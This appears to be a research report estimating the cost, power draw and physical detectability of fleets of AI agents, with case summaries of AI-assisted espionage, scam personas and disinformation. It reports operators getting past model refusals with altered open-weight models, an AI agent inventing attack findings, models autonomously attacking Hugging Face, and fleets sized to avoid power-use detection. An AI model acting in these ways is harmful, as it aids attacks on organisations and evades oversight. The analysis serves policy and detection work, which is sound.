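| DeepSeek V4 Pro, three B300 servers | $1.1–1.4 million | $127 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.2, 28 H100 servers | up to $9 million | up to $780 | up to $0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 90 H200 servers | $29 million | $2,500 | $2.51 |
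| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 32 H200s, basic | $1.3 million | $111 | $0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 128 H200s, basic | $5.2 million | $445 | $0.45 |
| GLM-5.2, 125 B200 servers, basic | $45 million | $5,300 | $5.29 |

An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. With a full load of about 4,100 agents, the GB300 rack's cost falls from $0.38 to $0.09 per agent-hour. If the true rent is twice the B200's, the cost is $0.18. The tools can then cost more than the model. Cloud companies have long charged around five cents an hour for a virtual processor, so running an agent's tools on four of them would add about $0.20 per agent-hour.

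The H200 figure of $2.51 is probably too high for a skilled operator today. It is 27 times the cost in a full GB300 rack, but NVIDIA puts the rack's cost-per-token advantage at no more than tenfold on AgentX with the same model. At ten times the rack's cost, the H200 figure would be about $0.92. Artificial Analysis measured the H200 in June, before many of the software improvements.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. A server with eight H200s rents for $28 an hour and uses about 13 kW including cooling, which costs $1.30 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A high electricity price would therefore hardly deter an operator, though the site must still be able to supply the power.

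Renting is cheaper for a short campaign. The price of an H200 equals about 16 months of continuous rent, and the price of a B200 about 12. Renting three B300 servers to run 1,000 agents for a month would cost around $93,000, while buying them would cost more than a million dollars. Owners can resell the machines, and if they do, buying breaks even sooner.

### Busy hours and hosted services

These costs assume that the GPUs work around the clock, but most company systems use them far less. imec cites published data that put average GPU use at 15 to 22% in services for companies' own developers, and estimates that even well-run systems rarely exceed 25 to 35%. Developers don't work at night, but the company still pays for the hardware then.

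A fleet of unattended agents can also work at night, so its owner gets three or four times as much work from the same hardware. imec expects companies to move toward running automated agents when the hardware would otherwise be idle.

The alternative to buying or renting GPUs is a hosted service, which charges per token. imec compared the options on its 64 programming tasks. The last column shows the GPU rent, or the service's charge for Opus 4.8, divided by the number of tasks each model solved.

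| Model and hardware | Hosted service | Owned, always busy | Owned, busy 30% of the time | Rented | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one H200 | $57.67 | $0.43 | $1.43 | $1.62 | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, four H200s | $2.13 | $1.90 | $6.33 | $7.19 | $0.27 |
| GLM-5.2, eight B200s | $92 | $13.84 | $46.12 | $71.23 | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $98 | – | – | – | $2.45 |

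The ownership costs leave out electricity and maintenance. For each system, imec chose the number of sessions that made the best use of the GPUs, even if a developer would find the system slow at that load.

Hosted prices depend heavily on how the provider charges for repeated input, which is read from a cache and makes up most of a coding agent's input. DeepSeek charges very little for it. Alibaba's list price for the Qwen model had no such discount, so its service cost 35 times as much as a rented GPU. Four owned H200s would have to be busy 89% of the time for five years to cost less than DeepSeek's service, while the B200 server costs less than hosted GLM-5.2 at 15% use.

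Renting GPUs to run V4 Flash costs an operator more than three times as much as using DeepSeek's own service. On cost alone, many operators would choose the provider, which can see their requests. For GLM-5.2, renting GPUs is cheaper than using the provider's service, but only by 23%.

imec did little tuning, and better settings would favor owned and rented hardware. The four H200s wrote 1,381 tokens per second with 32 sessions and 1,717 with 64. An operator who doesn't mind slower agents gets 24% more output for the same money without changing anything else.

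### Older GPUs

New chips lead the tables above, but old ones can still be the cheapest choice for some models. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026 by a company that tracks GPU rental prices, estimates the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's mixture-of-experts model. The base case allows for some spare capacity:

| GPU | Cost per million output tokens, fully used | Cost per million output tokens, base case |
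|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.12 | $0.29 |
| H100 | $0.27 | $0.64 |
| H200 | $0.35 | $0.98 |
| B200 | $0.15 | $0.47 |

Nvidia announced the A100 in 2020, two years before the H100. The A100 still produced tokens on this model at less than half the H100's cost, because it rents for much less. But with Llama 2 70B, a dense model, its tokens cost slightly more than the H100's.

The comparison is imperfect because the A100 and H100 results for gpt-oss-120b come from different testers using different software, Ornn estimated the A100's cost for the dense model, and none of the results come from agents with long contexts. An agent that writes 30 tokens per second 40% of the time produces about 43,000 tokens an hour. In Ornn's base case, this would cost little more than one cent an hour on an A100, but storing and reading a long context would raise the cost considerably.

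Rental markets suggest that A100s remain useful. According to Ornn, customers had rented 74% of listed A100 capacity in March 2026 and 90% in September, even though listed capacity grew by 13% and the price rose by 20%. A five-year contract for an A100 costs 80% as much per hour as a one-month contract, compared with 60% for an H100 and 44% for an H200. These contract prices are analysts' estimates, not actual offers.

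Ornn argues that long-running agents help keep old GPUs in demand because these agents tolerate delays and can run on many kinds of hardware. Its data show that a count of only the newest chips would miss hardware that can run a fleet, but not that open-weight models caused the rise in A100 rentals. With 90% of the listed A100s already rented, an operator might struggle to find thousands of them at short notice.

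### What 1,000 desktops would draw

Each DGX Spark handles one or two coding agents with the small Qwen model, so a fleet of 1,000 agents would need 500 to 1,000 Sparks. These would cost $3 million to $6 million at the November price of $5,999 each. A Spark's adapter supplies at most 240 watts, so 1,000 Sparks could draw up to 240 kW.

That is 120 to 240 watts per agent before cooling. A full GB300 rack needs about 42 watts per agent with cooling included, and it runs a model with 46 times as many parameters. Neither figure includes power for the agents' tools.

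The Sparks would probably draw less power than their adapters can supply, judging by the reading of 134 watts for four GB10 machines. If each Spark drew 100 watts from the wall, each agent would use 50 to 100 watts, which is still more than an agent in the rack would use.

The rack has this advantage only when it is busy. With 1,000 agents, a quarter of its capacity, it could draw up to 176 watts per agent, about the same as a Spark at its limit. Three B300 servers suit a fleet of this size better. They would draw about 55 watts per agent and cost $1.1 million to $1.4 million.

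Older server hardware with basic settings has a much smaller advantage over desktops. imec ran 32 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Flash on four H200s, at 210 watts and a purchase price of about $5,000 per agent. A Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra chip runs DeepSeek's updated Flash model for one or two agents, at 125 to 250 watts and $6,100 to $12,300 per agent. The servers are somewhat cheaper to buy but use about the same power per agent, because untuned software gets only part of the benefit of batching.

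### How quickly these figures change

NVIDIA reports that, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack. The company ran this test itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it at publication.

The factor of 30 applies at 160 tokens per second for each user. Any system can serve only a few users at close to its maximum speed, so a faster chip has its largest lead there. An unattended fleet can work at 30 tokens per second or less, where the gain should be much smaller. In SemiAnalysis' list of loads for V4.1 Flash, the highest load on Vera Rubin was only 45% above the highest on the GB300 rack, though neither was a measured limit.

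Better models lower the cost faster than better chips do. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price falls in a year to about 8% of its starting level (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08), or roughly one-thirteenth.

The estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They find that this price fell six times as fast as the price of computing, so most of the decline must come from models that need less computing for the same result, along with better software and lower margins.

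If the cost of agents fell at the same rate, work that costs $0.78 per agent-hour on H100s today would cost about $0.06 a year from now. However, the trend is based on short benchmark questions, and long tasks with tools may not follow it. The trend is also for a fixed level of performance. The strongest open-weight model grew from 1.6 trillion to 2.8 trillion parameters between April and July 2026, and an operator who always wants the strongest model loses part of the savings to its larger size.

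A given amount of computing power can also support a growing number of agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with measurements of how well each chip runs agents. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A limit stated in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power, would allow a larger fleet every year unless regulators lowered it.

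### A fleet's share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents all the new AI chips could run. Li and Bye start from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027, because its supply limits chip production. They convert that memory into a number of GB300-equivalent GPUs and multiply by the number of agents each GPU can run at once.

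Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on frontier models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, according to Li and Bye. This compares only hours, and agents may work faster than people or do worse work. By the same measure, a fleet of 1,000 agents would match the hours of about 4,200 full-time employees.

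With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. If Epoch AI assumed a density close to Nvidia's 57.5 agents per GPU, there would be around 33 million GPUs, each running one to five frontier agents. The choice of model would then change the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 58, as large a difference as that between the rows for a single fleet.

Such estimates also depend on the method. Epoch AI earlier estimated 7 million "digital workers" for OpenAI alone, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, by comparing the tokens OpenAI's models process with the amount of thinking a person does in a working day. The later method counts running sessions, so it doesn't require deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. But it assumes that every chip is in service running agents, and Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centers could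 keep some of the hardware out of service.

The fleets considered here are tiny compared with any of these totals. Ten thousand agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro would use about 1/190,000 of the capacity Li and Bye estimate for that model. A 0.1% error in a worldwide chip count would equal almost 200 such fleets.

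## How many agents a misuse campaign or autonomous operation needs

Fleets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents are convenient sizes for calculating hardware, but most known misuse campaigns are near the low end of that range or below it. One hacker attacked hundreds of organizations with 12 agents. An influence network that published 19,000 articles a month could have written them all on one desktop computer. Thousands of agents are useful mainly for large searches with a short deadline.

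### Documented campaigns

Most public evidence comes from AI companies that found misuse on their own services. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers an operation the company detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

Security researchers have also documented operators who ran open-weight models themselves. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone hacker in Taiwan, and Recorded Future (2025) tracks CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites. The figure for CopyCop's output comes from Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*.

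| Operation | Agents | Duration | Targets | Who ran the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage by a Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | unknown | at least several days | about 30 organizations | Anthropic |
| Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group that included two students, 2026 | 13 on a fixed schedule, plus temporary subagents | at least a month | about 50 organizations | Anthropic |
| One French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | unknown | one month | 42 organizations, at least 14 of them breached | Anthropic, through keys stolen from its customers |
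| Fake dating apps, 2026 | 4,700 personas | two weeks observed | at least 25,000 people | Anthropic and other providers |
| BOSSAI, one operator in Taiwan, 2026 | 12 | unknown | hundreds of organizations in 11 countries | the operator |
| CopyCop | unknown | still active in 2025 | readers in several countries, with over 19,000 articles a month at one stage | CopyCop |

In four of the six cases, the operators used a company's hosted model, and the hacktivist did so without paying. Some criminals who advertise their own model also depend on hosted ones. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service that advertised its own model, relied on commercial models.

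Operators may also use different models at different stages of their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting, describes four groups that used mostly Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. One of the groups compromised at least 15 organizations.

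This evidence probably understates the use of self-hosted models, because no AI company sees the requests sent to them. CrowdStrike, a security company, could study the four groups because they had left their systems open on the web. More careful operators would not appear in this sample.

Governments also have reason to keep a model in-house. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local models at the service's site. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which ended the design work but did not affect the finished platform.

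The largest volume of requests in the 2026 report came from a different kind of misuse, copying Claude itself. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect training data for Qwen models, sending Claude nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak. That is about 35 requests per second, roughly what 1,000 working agents would send. Operators could not use an open-weight model in place of Claude for this purpose.

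### Short messages to many people

The dating-app operation had 4,700 personas, but far fewer of them needed the model at any one moment. A persona is a stored profile with its conversations, and the model runs only when someone is due a reply. The personas produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks:

2,360,000 messages ÷ 1,209,600 seconds = about 2 messages per second

If a reply is 50 tokens long, the model needs less than two seconds to write it at 30 tokens per second, so about four requests would be active on average. If traffic tripled in the evening, about 12 would be active. In imec's test, one H200 running the small Qwen model handled 32 coding sessions, which are much heavier work.

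Reading the conversations would not change this estimate much. If each reply required 2,000 tokens of instructions and earlier messages, the model would read about 4,000 tokens per second. A DGX Spark can process 6,300 tokens per second with the same model. One H200 could therefore have run all 4,700 personas, if a small open-weight model could hold these conversations as convincingly as Claude did.

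A campaign 100 times as large, reaching 2.5 million people, would need at most about 100 H200s. They would fill 13 servers and draw about 170 kW, including cooling. The equipment would need its own room, but it would still be a small data center.

The operation's need for people would be harder to meet at that size. Its owners mixed real people into the same feed, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and convince users that the app was genuine. With 4,700 personas, that ratio suggests about 1,600 real participants. At 100 times the size, the owners would have to recruit and pay about 160,000.

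Writing articles takes even less computing than running chats. If each of CopyCop's 19,000 monthly articles was 1,000 tokens long, the model had to generate an average of about seven tokens per second. Recorded Future identified two 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 as the likely models. A DGX Spark could generate up to 34 tokens per second with a model of this size at 8 bits per parameter.

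Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes self-hosting as new, and the output figure is older. The network may therefore never have written that many articles on its own hardware, but one desktop would have been enough.

Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) suggested that computing would not be the main expense. In that analysis, people still reviewed the model's output, and a very reliable model could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%. Monitoring by AI companies would do little to raise propagandists' costs if they could switch to an open-weight model.

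Prices have fallen steeply since then. In early 2023, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for its largest GPT-3 model, so 19,000 articles of 1,000 tokens would have cost $380. At Ornn's 2026 estimate of $0.29 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b on A100s, they would cost about $6. But if someone spent two minutes checking each article, that would take about 630 hours a month, equivalent to four full-time employees.

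Publishing many articles does not guarantee an audience. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them, but most drew little visible response from real people. The influence operations in the report with the widest genuine reach used radio and television stations that already had an audience.

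Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise found that AI had not given influence campaigns any breakthrough capability. Adding agents would produce more text, which these campaigns already have enough of.

### Sustained skilled work

Breaking into an organization's network takes many steps, and each depends on what the attacker found in the last one. An agent doing this work needs a long context and may run for hours. In the September 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and groups of Claude agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate. They broke into a handful of the roughly 30 organizations targeted.

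Anthropic did not publish the number of agents, but it did report a peak rate of "multiple operations per second." In Zhu and colleagues' recordings of coding agents, an average step took about 28 seconds, including the time the tools ran. If the hackers' agents worked at a similar pace, their number follows from the rate:

agents = operations per second × seconds per step

Three operations per second would require about 84 agents, or around three per target, and two to five per second would require 56 to 140. The true number would be lower if one step could start several operations. The peak may also have been short, because Anthropic counted thousands of requests, and 5,000 requests at three per second take less than half an hour.

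One server with eight B300s could run 140 such agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, since it handled 384 coding sessions in SemiAnalysis's test. It would draw about 18 kW with cooling. With GLM-5.2 on H100s, 56 to 140 agents would need two to four servers and 27 to 53 kW.

An operator with this hardware today would probably have a more capable model than the espionage group had. On imec's programming tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released after the campaign. But programming tests are only a partial guide to skill at intrusion.

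Lawful projects show how much a few dozen capable agents can do. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by its staff finished it in 24 days. In November, Anthropic reported that dozens of agents under one researcher had taken 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

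If "dozens" means 50, the two projects took about 13,000 and 29,000 agent-hours. Fifty agents would use about an eighth of a B300 server's capacity, and renting the whole server for 24 days would cost about $24,000. So a fleet that outsiders would hardly notice can do work that would take human experts years, if its model is good enough, but Anthropic used its own models rather than open-weight ones.

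Formal proofs also suit agents unusually well, because a program can check every step and reject the wrong ones. Hackers have no such check for much of their work. In the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to verify its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

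The same report gives two examples of how Claude and a person divided the work. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the person for 5 to 20 minutes. At these ratios, one reviewer could keep about 18 to 30 such jobs running at once.

So one or two people on duty could have supervised work on all 30 targets. A thousand simultaneous jobs would need 33 to 56 reviewers on duty, and a total staff several times that size to cover nights and weekends. If attackers keep supervising agents this way, a large fleet needs a large staff as well as more GPUs.

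### Mass parallel search

Searching software for flaws is easier to divide among agents than an intrusion is. In the largest example here that used an open-weight model, Z.ai and Chinese security teams searched 269 projects.

Attackers do similar work on a smaller scale. The Chinese-speaking espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report kept agents working on network equipment software, and one of these efforts identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test ways of exploiting them.

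Google also found its first case in which it believes criminals used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown flaw. They had planned to use the code against many victims at once, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this.

Suppose an organization wants to search 10,000 software projects, and each takes an agent ten hours. The whole job is 100,000 agent-hours, whoever does it and for whatever purpose. The number of agents then depends on the deadline. The table uses 48 agents per GPU for DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s and 4.6 for GLM-5.2 on H100s, and rounds up to whole servers:

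| Time allowed | Agents | B300s | Site power | H100s | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 139 | 8 | 18 kW | 32 | 53 kW |
| 7 days | 595 | 16 | 36 kW | 136 | 225 kW |
| 1 day | 4,167 | 88 | 200 kW | 912 | 1.5 MW |

Search is the type of work most likely to need a conspicuous fleet, but only when it is urgent. An attacker may want to exploit a flaw before the vendor fixes it, or a defender may want to get it fixed first.

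Someone also has to check the results. Z.ai's search found about nine flaws per project. At that rate, 10,000 projects would yield about 90,000 flaws, and checking them at ten minutes each would take one person about seven years of full-time work. Agents can do some of the checking. The Chinese-speaking group's agents tested their findings on laboratory copies of the products, which reduces the human work but requires more computing.

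Some mass searches hardly need AI. An associate of the extortion group ShinyHunters scanned 1.8 million Android apps for exposed passwords and keys, using ordinary scanning software on ten rented cloud machines. An operator running such a search can use agents only for the small share of results that require judgment.

### Does a larger fleet do more harm?

The first evidence that scale matters is a rise in the number of attacks. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, though DeepSeek's models are popular with these groups. The finding doesn't show how many more attacks succeeded, and other changes over the same period may explain part of the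 rise.

Agents also make it easy to repeat a method that has worked once. A Russian-speaking criminal described in Anthropic's 2026 report found a way into one AI company's systems and then tried it, with small changes, on about 30 others in four days. Anthropic argues that cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to target victims who previously weren't worth the effort. That would favor larger fleets, because an operator could profit even if only a few attempts in a thousand succeeded.

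Speed also matters, because defenders have to notice an attack in time to stop it. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A group that can do this to many companies at once could finish before the first victim warns the others.

Other cases suggest that a few good agents are more useful than many poor ones. The operator of BOSSAI first tried commercial models, which helped build the system but refused to carry out attacks. Chinese open-weight models also refused, so the operator turned to local versions altered to remove refusals. According to Acronis, these were less effective and didn't have enough computing power.

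The 12 agents still breached universities and emergency services and stole medical data. But they made many mistakes and produced more material than one person could review. They skipped some potentially valuable targets because they judged those targets to be outside their instructions. More GPUs would have relieved the shortage of computing power, but using them to run more agents would have given the operator even more to review.

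*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a campaign from Zhuhai, China, in which one person connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent program. The agent searched for known flaws and tried to exploit three of them on its own, but all three attempts failed. The person's manual attacks did better and in one case yielded stolen data, but the campaign did not fully compromise any of its intended targets.

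A 100-agent version of that campaign might just have produced more failures. The agent's attempts failed because the targets required a login or had disabled the feature it tried to use. But agents trying the same attack on many more systems would eventually find one with weaker settings. A larger fleet therefore helps an operator who will take any victim much more than one who wants a particular organization's secrets.

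According to Anthropic, people still choose the targets, review the results and turn stolen data into money, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step. In another study, of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, the ability to organize AI into a working system, had replaced technical skill as what set the most dangerous users apart.

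In the documented cases, the quality and organization of the agents appear to have mattered more than their number. Operators have gone from attacking a few targets to attacking dozens or hundreds, and in the one self-hosted attack with a known agent count, 12 were enough. None of these cases shows an attacker benefiting from using 1,000 agents instead of 100. That may be because few have tried, or because those who did have not been caught.

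### Operations without human direction

Parts of some operations already run without people. The Chinese-speaking group's 13 scheduled agents collected documents from public websites while the group's members were away. In July 2026, OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack (Shen, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*).

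Researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for much more capable systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or perhaps an intelligence agency. Extending recent trends in AI capability suggests that such systems would arrive around 2028 to 2030, assuming the trends continue and success on test tasks carries over to real operations.

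The operator would save mainly on labor. At the rental rates above, a server with eight B300s costs about $91,000 for three months and can run up to 384 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many security specialists earn more than $91,000 a year. The cost would be higher if the work needed a larger model or if many of the agents' attempts failed.

Full autonomy would also remove the human limit on fleet size. An operator who needs one reviewer for every 18 to 30 jobs has little use for thousands of agents without enough staff to review their work. If the agents could check their own results and choose their own targets, only GPUs and money would limit the fleet's size, so hardware would constrain these operations much more than it does now.

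## Physical signs of a fleet: electricity, heat and buildings

A fleet's hardware turns almost all of its electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. The power supply and the cooling both leave signs that a neighbor, a utility or a satellite may detect. The strength of these signs depends mainly on site power, which ranges from a few hundred watts for a desktop to more than 100 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 agents on older chips.

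### From a desktop to a data center

The average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), or an average of 1.2 kW. A DGX Spark drawing the full 240 watts its adapter can supply adds a fifth to that.

A server with eight GPUs needs 13 to 18 kW with cooling, which a house can supply. Many American homes have a 200-amp connection at 240 volts, which allows 48 kW. British homes have a main fuse of up to 100 amps at 230 volts, which allows 23 kW. But the server runs day and night, so it would use 11 to 15 times as much electricity as an average American household. It would stand out much less in a shop or workshop. EIA sales figures work out to an average of about 8 kW per commercial customer, a category that ranges from kiosks to office towers.

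One GB300 rack needs up to 176 kW with cooling, far more than a house can supply. For comparison, the average industrial customer uses roughly 115 kW, and a 45,000-square-foot American supermarket averages about 250 kW, based on close to 50 kWh per square foot a year.

About six such racks, or 75 of the older eight-GPU servers, bring a site to 1 MW, which is as much as hospitals and large factories draw. The utility often has to install a transformer for a customer this large. The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year. A site running 12,000 agents on three GB300 racks would need about 405 kW before cooling, so it could fall below that threshold.

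A 10 MW site uses as much electricity as about 8,000 American homes. It needs a high-voltage supply and large cooling equipment, and usually a row of backup generators. Texas requires cryptocurrency mines to register only if they draw more than 75 MW.

The next table places fleets on this scale, using the agent densities and the 30% allowance for cooling and losses from the earlier cost estimates. The two middle columns are for new chips and the last two for old ones.

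| Agents | DeepSeek V4 Pro, B300 servers | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 racks | GLM-5.2, H100 servers | DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 kW | 176 kW | 40 kW | 120 kW |
| 1,000 | 55 kW | 176 kW | 370 kW | 1.2 MW |
| 10,000 | 490 kW | 530 kW | 3.6 MW | 11.8 MW |
| 100,000 | 4.8 MW | 4.4 MW | 36 MW | 118 MW |

On new chips, 1,000 agents use as much power as a few shops, and 10,000 use as much as two supermarkets. On H200s, 1,000 agents use as much as a hospital, and 10,000 need a data center. If the agents use light tools, the processors that run those tools would add about 16 kW per 1,000 agents, including cooling.

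### What the electricity company knows

An operator who needs more power than the building's connection allows has to apply to the utility for a larger connection. The application states the expected load, and the utility checks whether its cables and transformers can carry it. For a new site of several megawatts, the utility learns about the load months or years before the hardware runs. It gets no notice if the building's connection already has enough capacity.

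Modern electricity meters take a reading every 15 to 60 minutes, which shows a site's daily pattern of use as well as its total. An office uses much less electricity at night, whereas an unattended fleet keeps working, so its use stays high and nearly constant.

Many other customers also draw steady power. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and factories that never stop. They examine how small a computing site can get before each method of finding it fails. They conclude that a 100 kW site has no distinctive power signature, because it could blend in with the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States.

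They also cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 100 kW, and 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. It probably leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Investigators could check a thousand sites one by one, but they would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large university campuses, which can also draw 10 MW.

No published test gives a false-alarm rate for finding AI hardware through meter data, but even a low rate would matter. If a utility screened a million business customers for flat loads and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would have to investigate 10,000 innocent customers, perhaps to find a single fleet.

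An outside government has a harder task, because it needs the utility's cooperation or must spy to get the data. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest estimating a site's computing from its energy use, but caution that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

### Cannabis farms and hidden cryptocurrency mines

Police and utilities have looked for hidden electrical loads for decades. Indoor cannabis farms need strong lamps and cryptocurrency mines run computers nonstop, so both use power much as a small fleet does.

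| Search | Approximate size | What raised suspicion | What searchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| House in Oregon, 1992 | probably several kW | tips, electricity bills, a warm roof and wall | more than 100 cannabis plants |
| Homes in British Columbia, from 2006 | above 3.9 kW on average | high electricity use | some cannabis farms, some ordinary homes |
| House in Ohio, reported in 2011 | unknown | high electricity use | computer servers |
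| Industrial unit near Birmingham, England, 2021 | perhaps 100 to 300 kW | visitors at all hours, wiring, ducts, heat seen by a drone | about 100 bitcoin-mining machines |
| Malaysia, 2020 to 2025 | unknown, nearly 14,000 sites | missing electricity, heat | illegal cryptocurrency mines |

The Oregon case reached the US Supreme Court as *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents in a car across the street had scanned a house with a thermal camera and found that the garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the house and the neighbors' homes. They used the scan, informants' tips and the electricity bills to get a search warrant. The Court ruled that the scan was itself a search, so American police now need a warrant before they scan a home with a thermal camera.

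British Columbia made this screening routine with a 2006 law that let municipalities ask the electricity company for the addresses of homes using more than 93 kWh a day, about three times the local average, so that inspectors could look for dangerous wiring. A single eight-GPU server with cooling uses 320 to 440 kWh a day and would have been far over the limit, as would some large houses with electric heating and a hot tub. The law would have caught the server only in a home, where such use is unusual.

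In the Ohio and Birmingham cases, investigators correctly noticed an unusual load, but they expected cannabis and found computers. A federal drug agent told the *Columbus Dispatch* about the Ohio house, which had looked like a major growing operation. The Birmingham mine drew about as much power as one GB300 rack, if each of its machines drew 1 to 3 kW. Someone searching for a fleet of agents could make the opposite mistake and find cannabis.

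The Birmingham miners had also connected themselves to the grid illegally, and electricity theft was the main clue in Malaysia. A utility can compare the electricity it sends to a neighborhood with the electricity it bills there, then look for the source of the difference. Malaysian officials put the losses at about $1.1 billion, or roughly $80,000 per site. A fleet operator who pays the bill creates no such difference, and so would be harder for a utility to find than the operators in these cases.

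Legal cryptocurrency mines are also hard to measure. In early 2024, the EIA identified 137 in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its figure of 10,275 MW for their combined capacity, an average of at least 75 MW each. Although the mines were this large, the EIA could only estimate that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity.

China's government cracked down on bitcoin mining in mid-2021, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's data showed the country's share of the world's mining falling to zero that July. By January 2022, the share was back to about 21%, or roughly 2 to 3 gigawatts. The data rely on miners' internet addresses, which can mislead. But if even half of that load was real, a national ban by a state that controls its power companies had failed to stop a load thousands of times larger than that of a 10,000-agent fleet on new chips.

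### Heat, cooling equipment and noise

A site that draws 1 MW has to get rid of 1 MW of heat. The equipment for this usually stands on the roof or beside the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten compare it at three sizes with what ordinary American buildings have:

| Site power | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | packaged air-conditioning units | on 43% of commercial buildings |
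| 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, long boxes with fans | central chillers of all types on 3% of commercial buildings |
| 10 MW | large cooling towers or water-cooled chiller plants | cooling towers of any type on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square meters |

A search of the roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States would turn up about 2.5 million with packaged units and nearly 180,000 with central chillers. Chillers at a small 1 MW data center look like those on a hospital or hotel.

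A 10 MW site can be identified by the size of its building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square meters, half the area of a large supermarket, but cooling towers are normally found at much bigger buildings. Of buildings above 18,500 square meters, 43% have a cooling tower. A row of tall towers beside a small building is therefore unusual, though the figures don't show how many factories look the same.

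The hardware is easier to recognize from inside the building than from the street, where only another cooler on the roof would be visible. A GB300 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and needs liquid cooling, so installing one may involve checking the floor and adding new pipes and a heavy electrical supply. The landlord, electricians and cooling engineers would probably recognize it as computing equipment.

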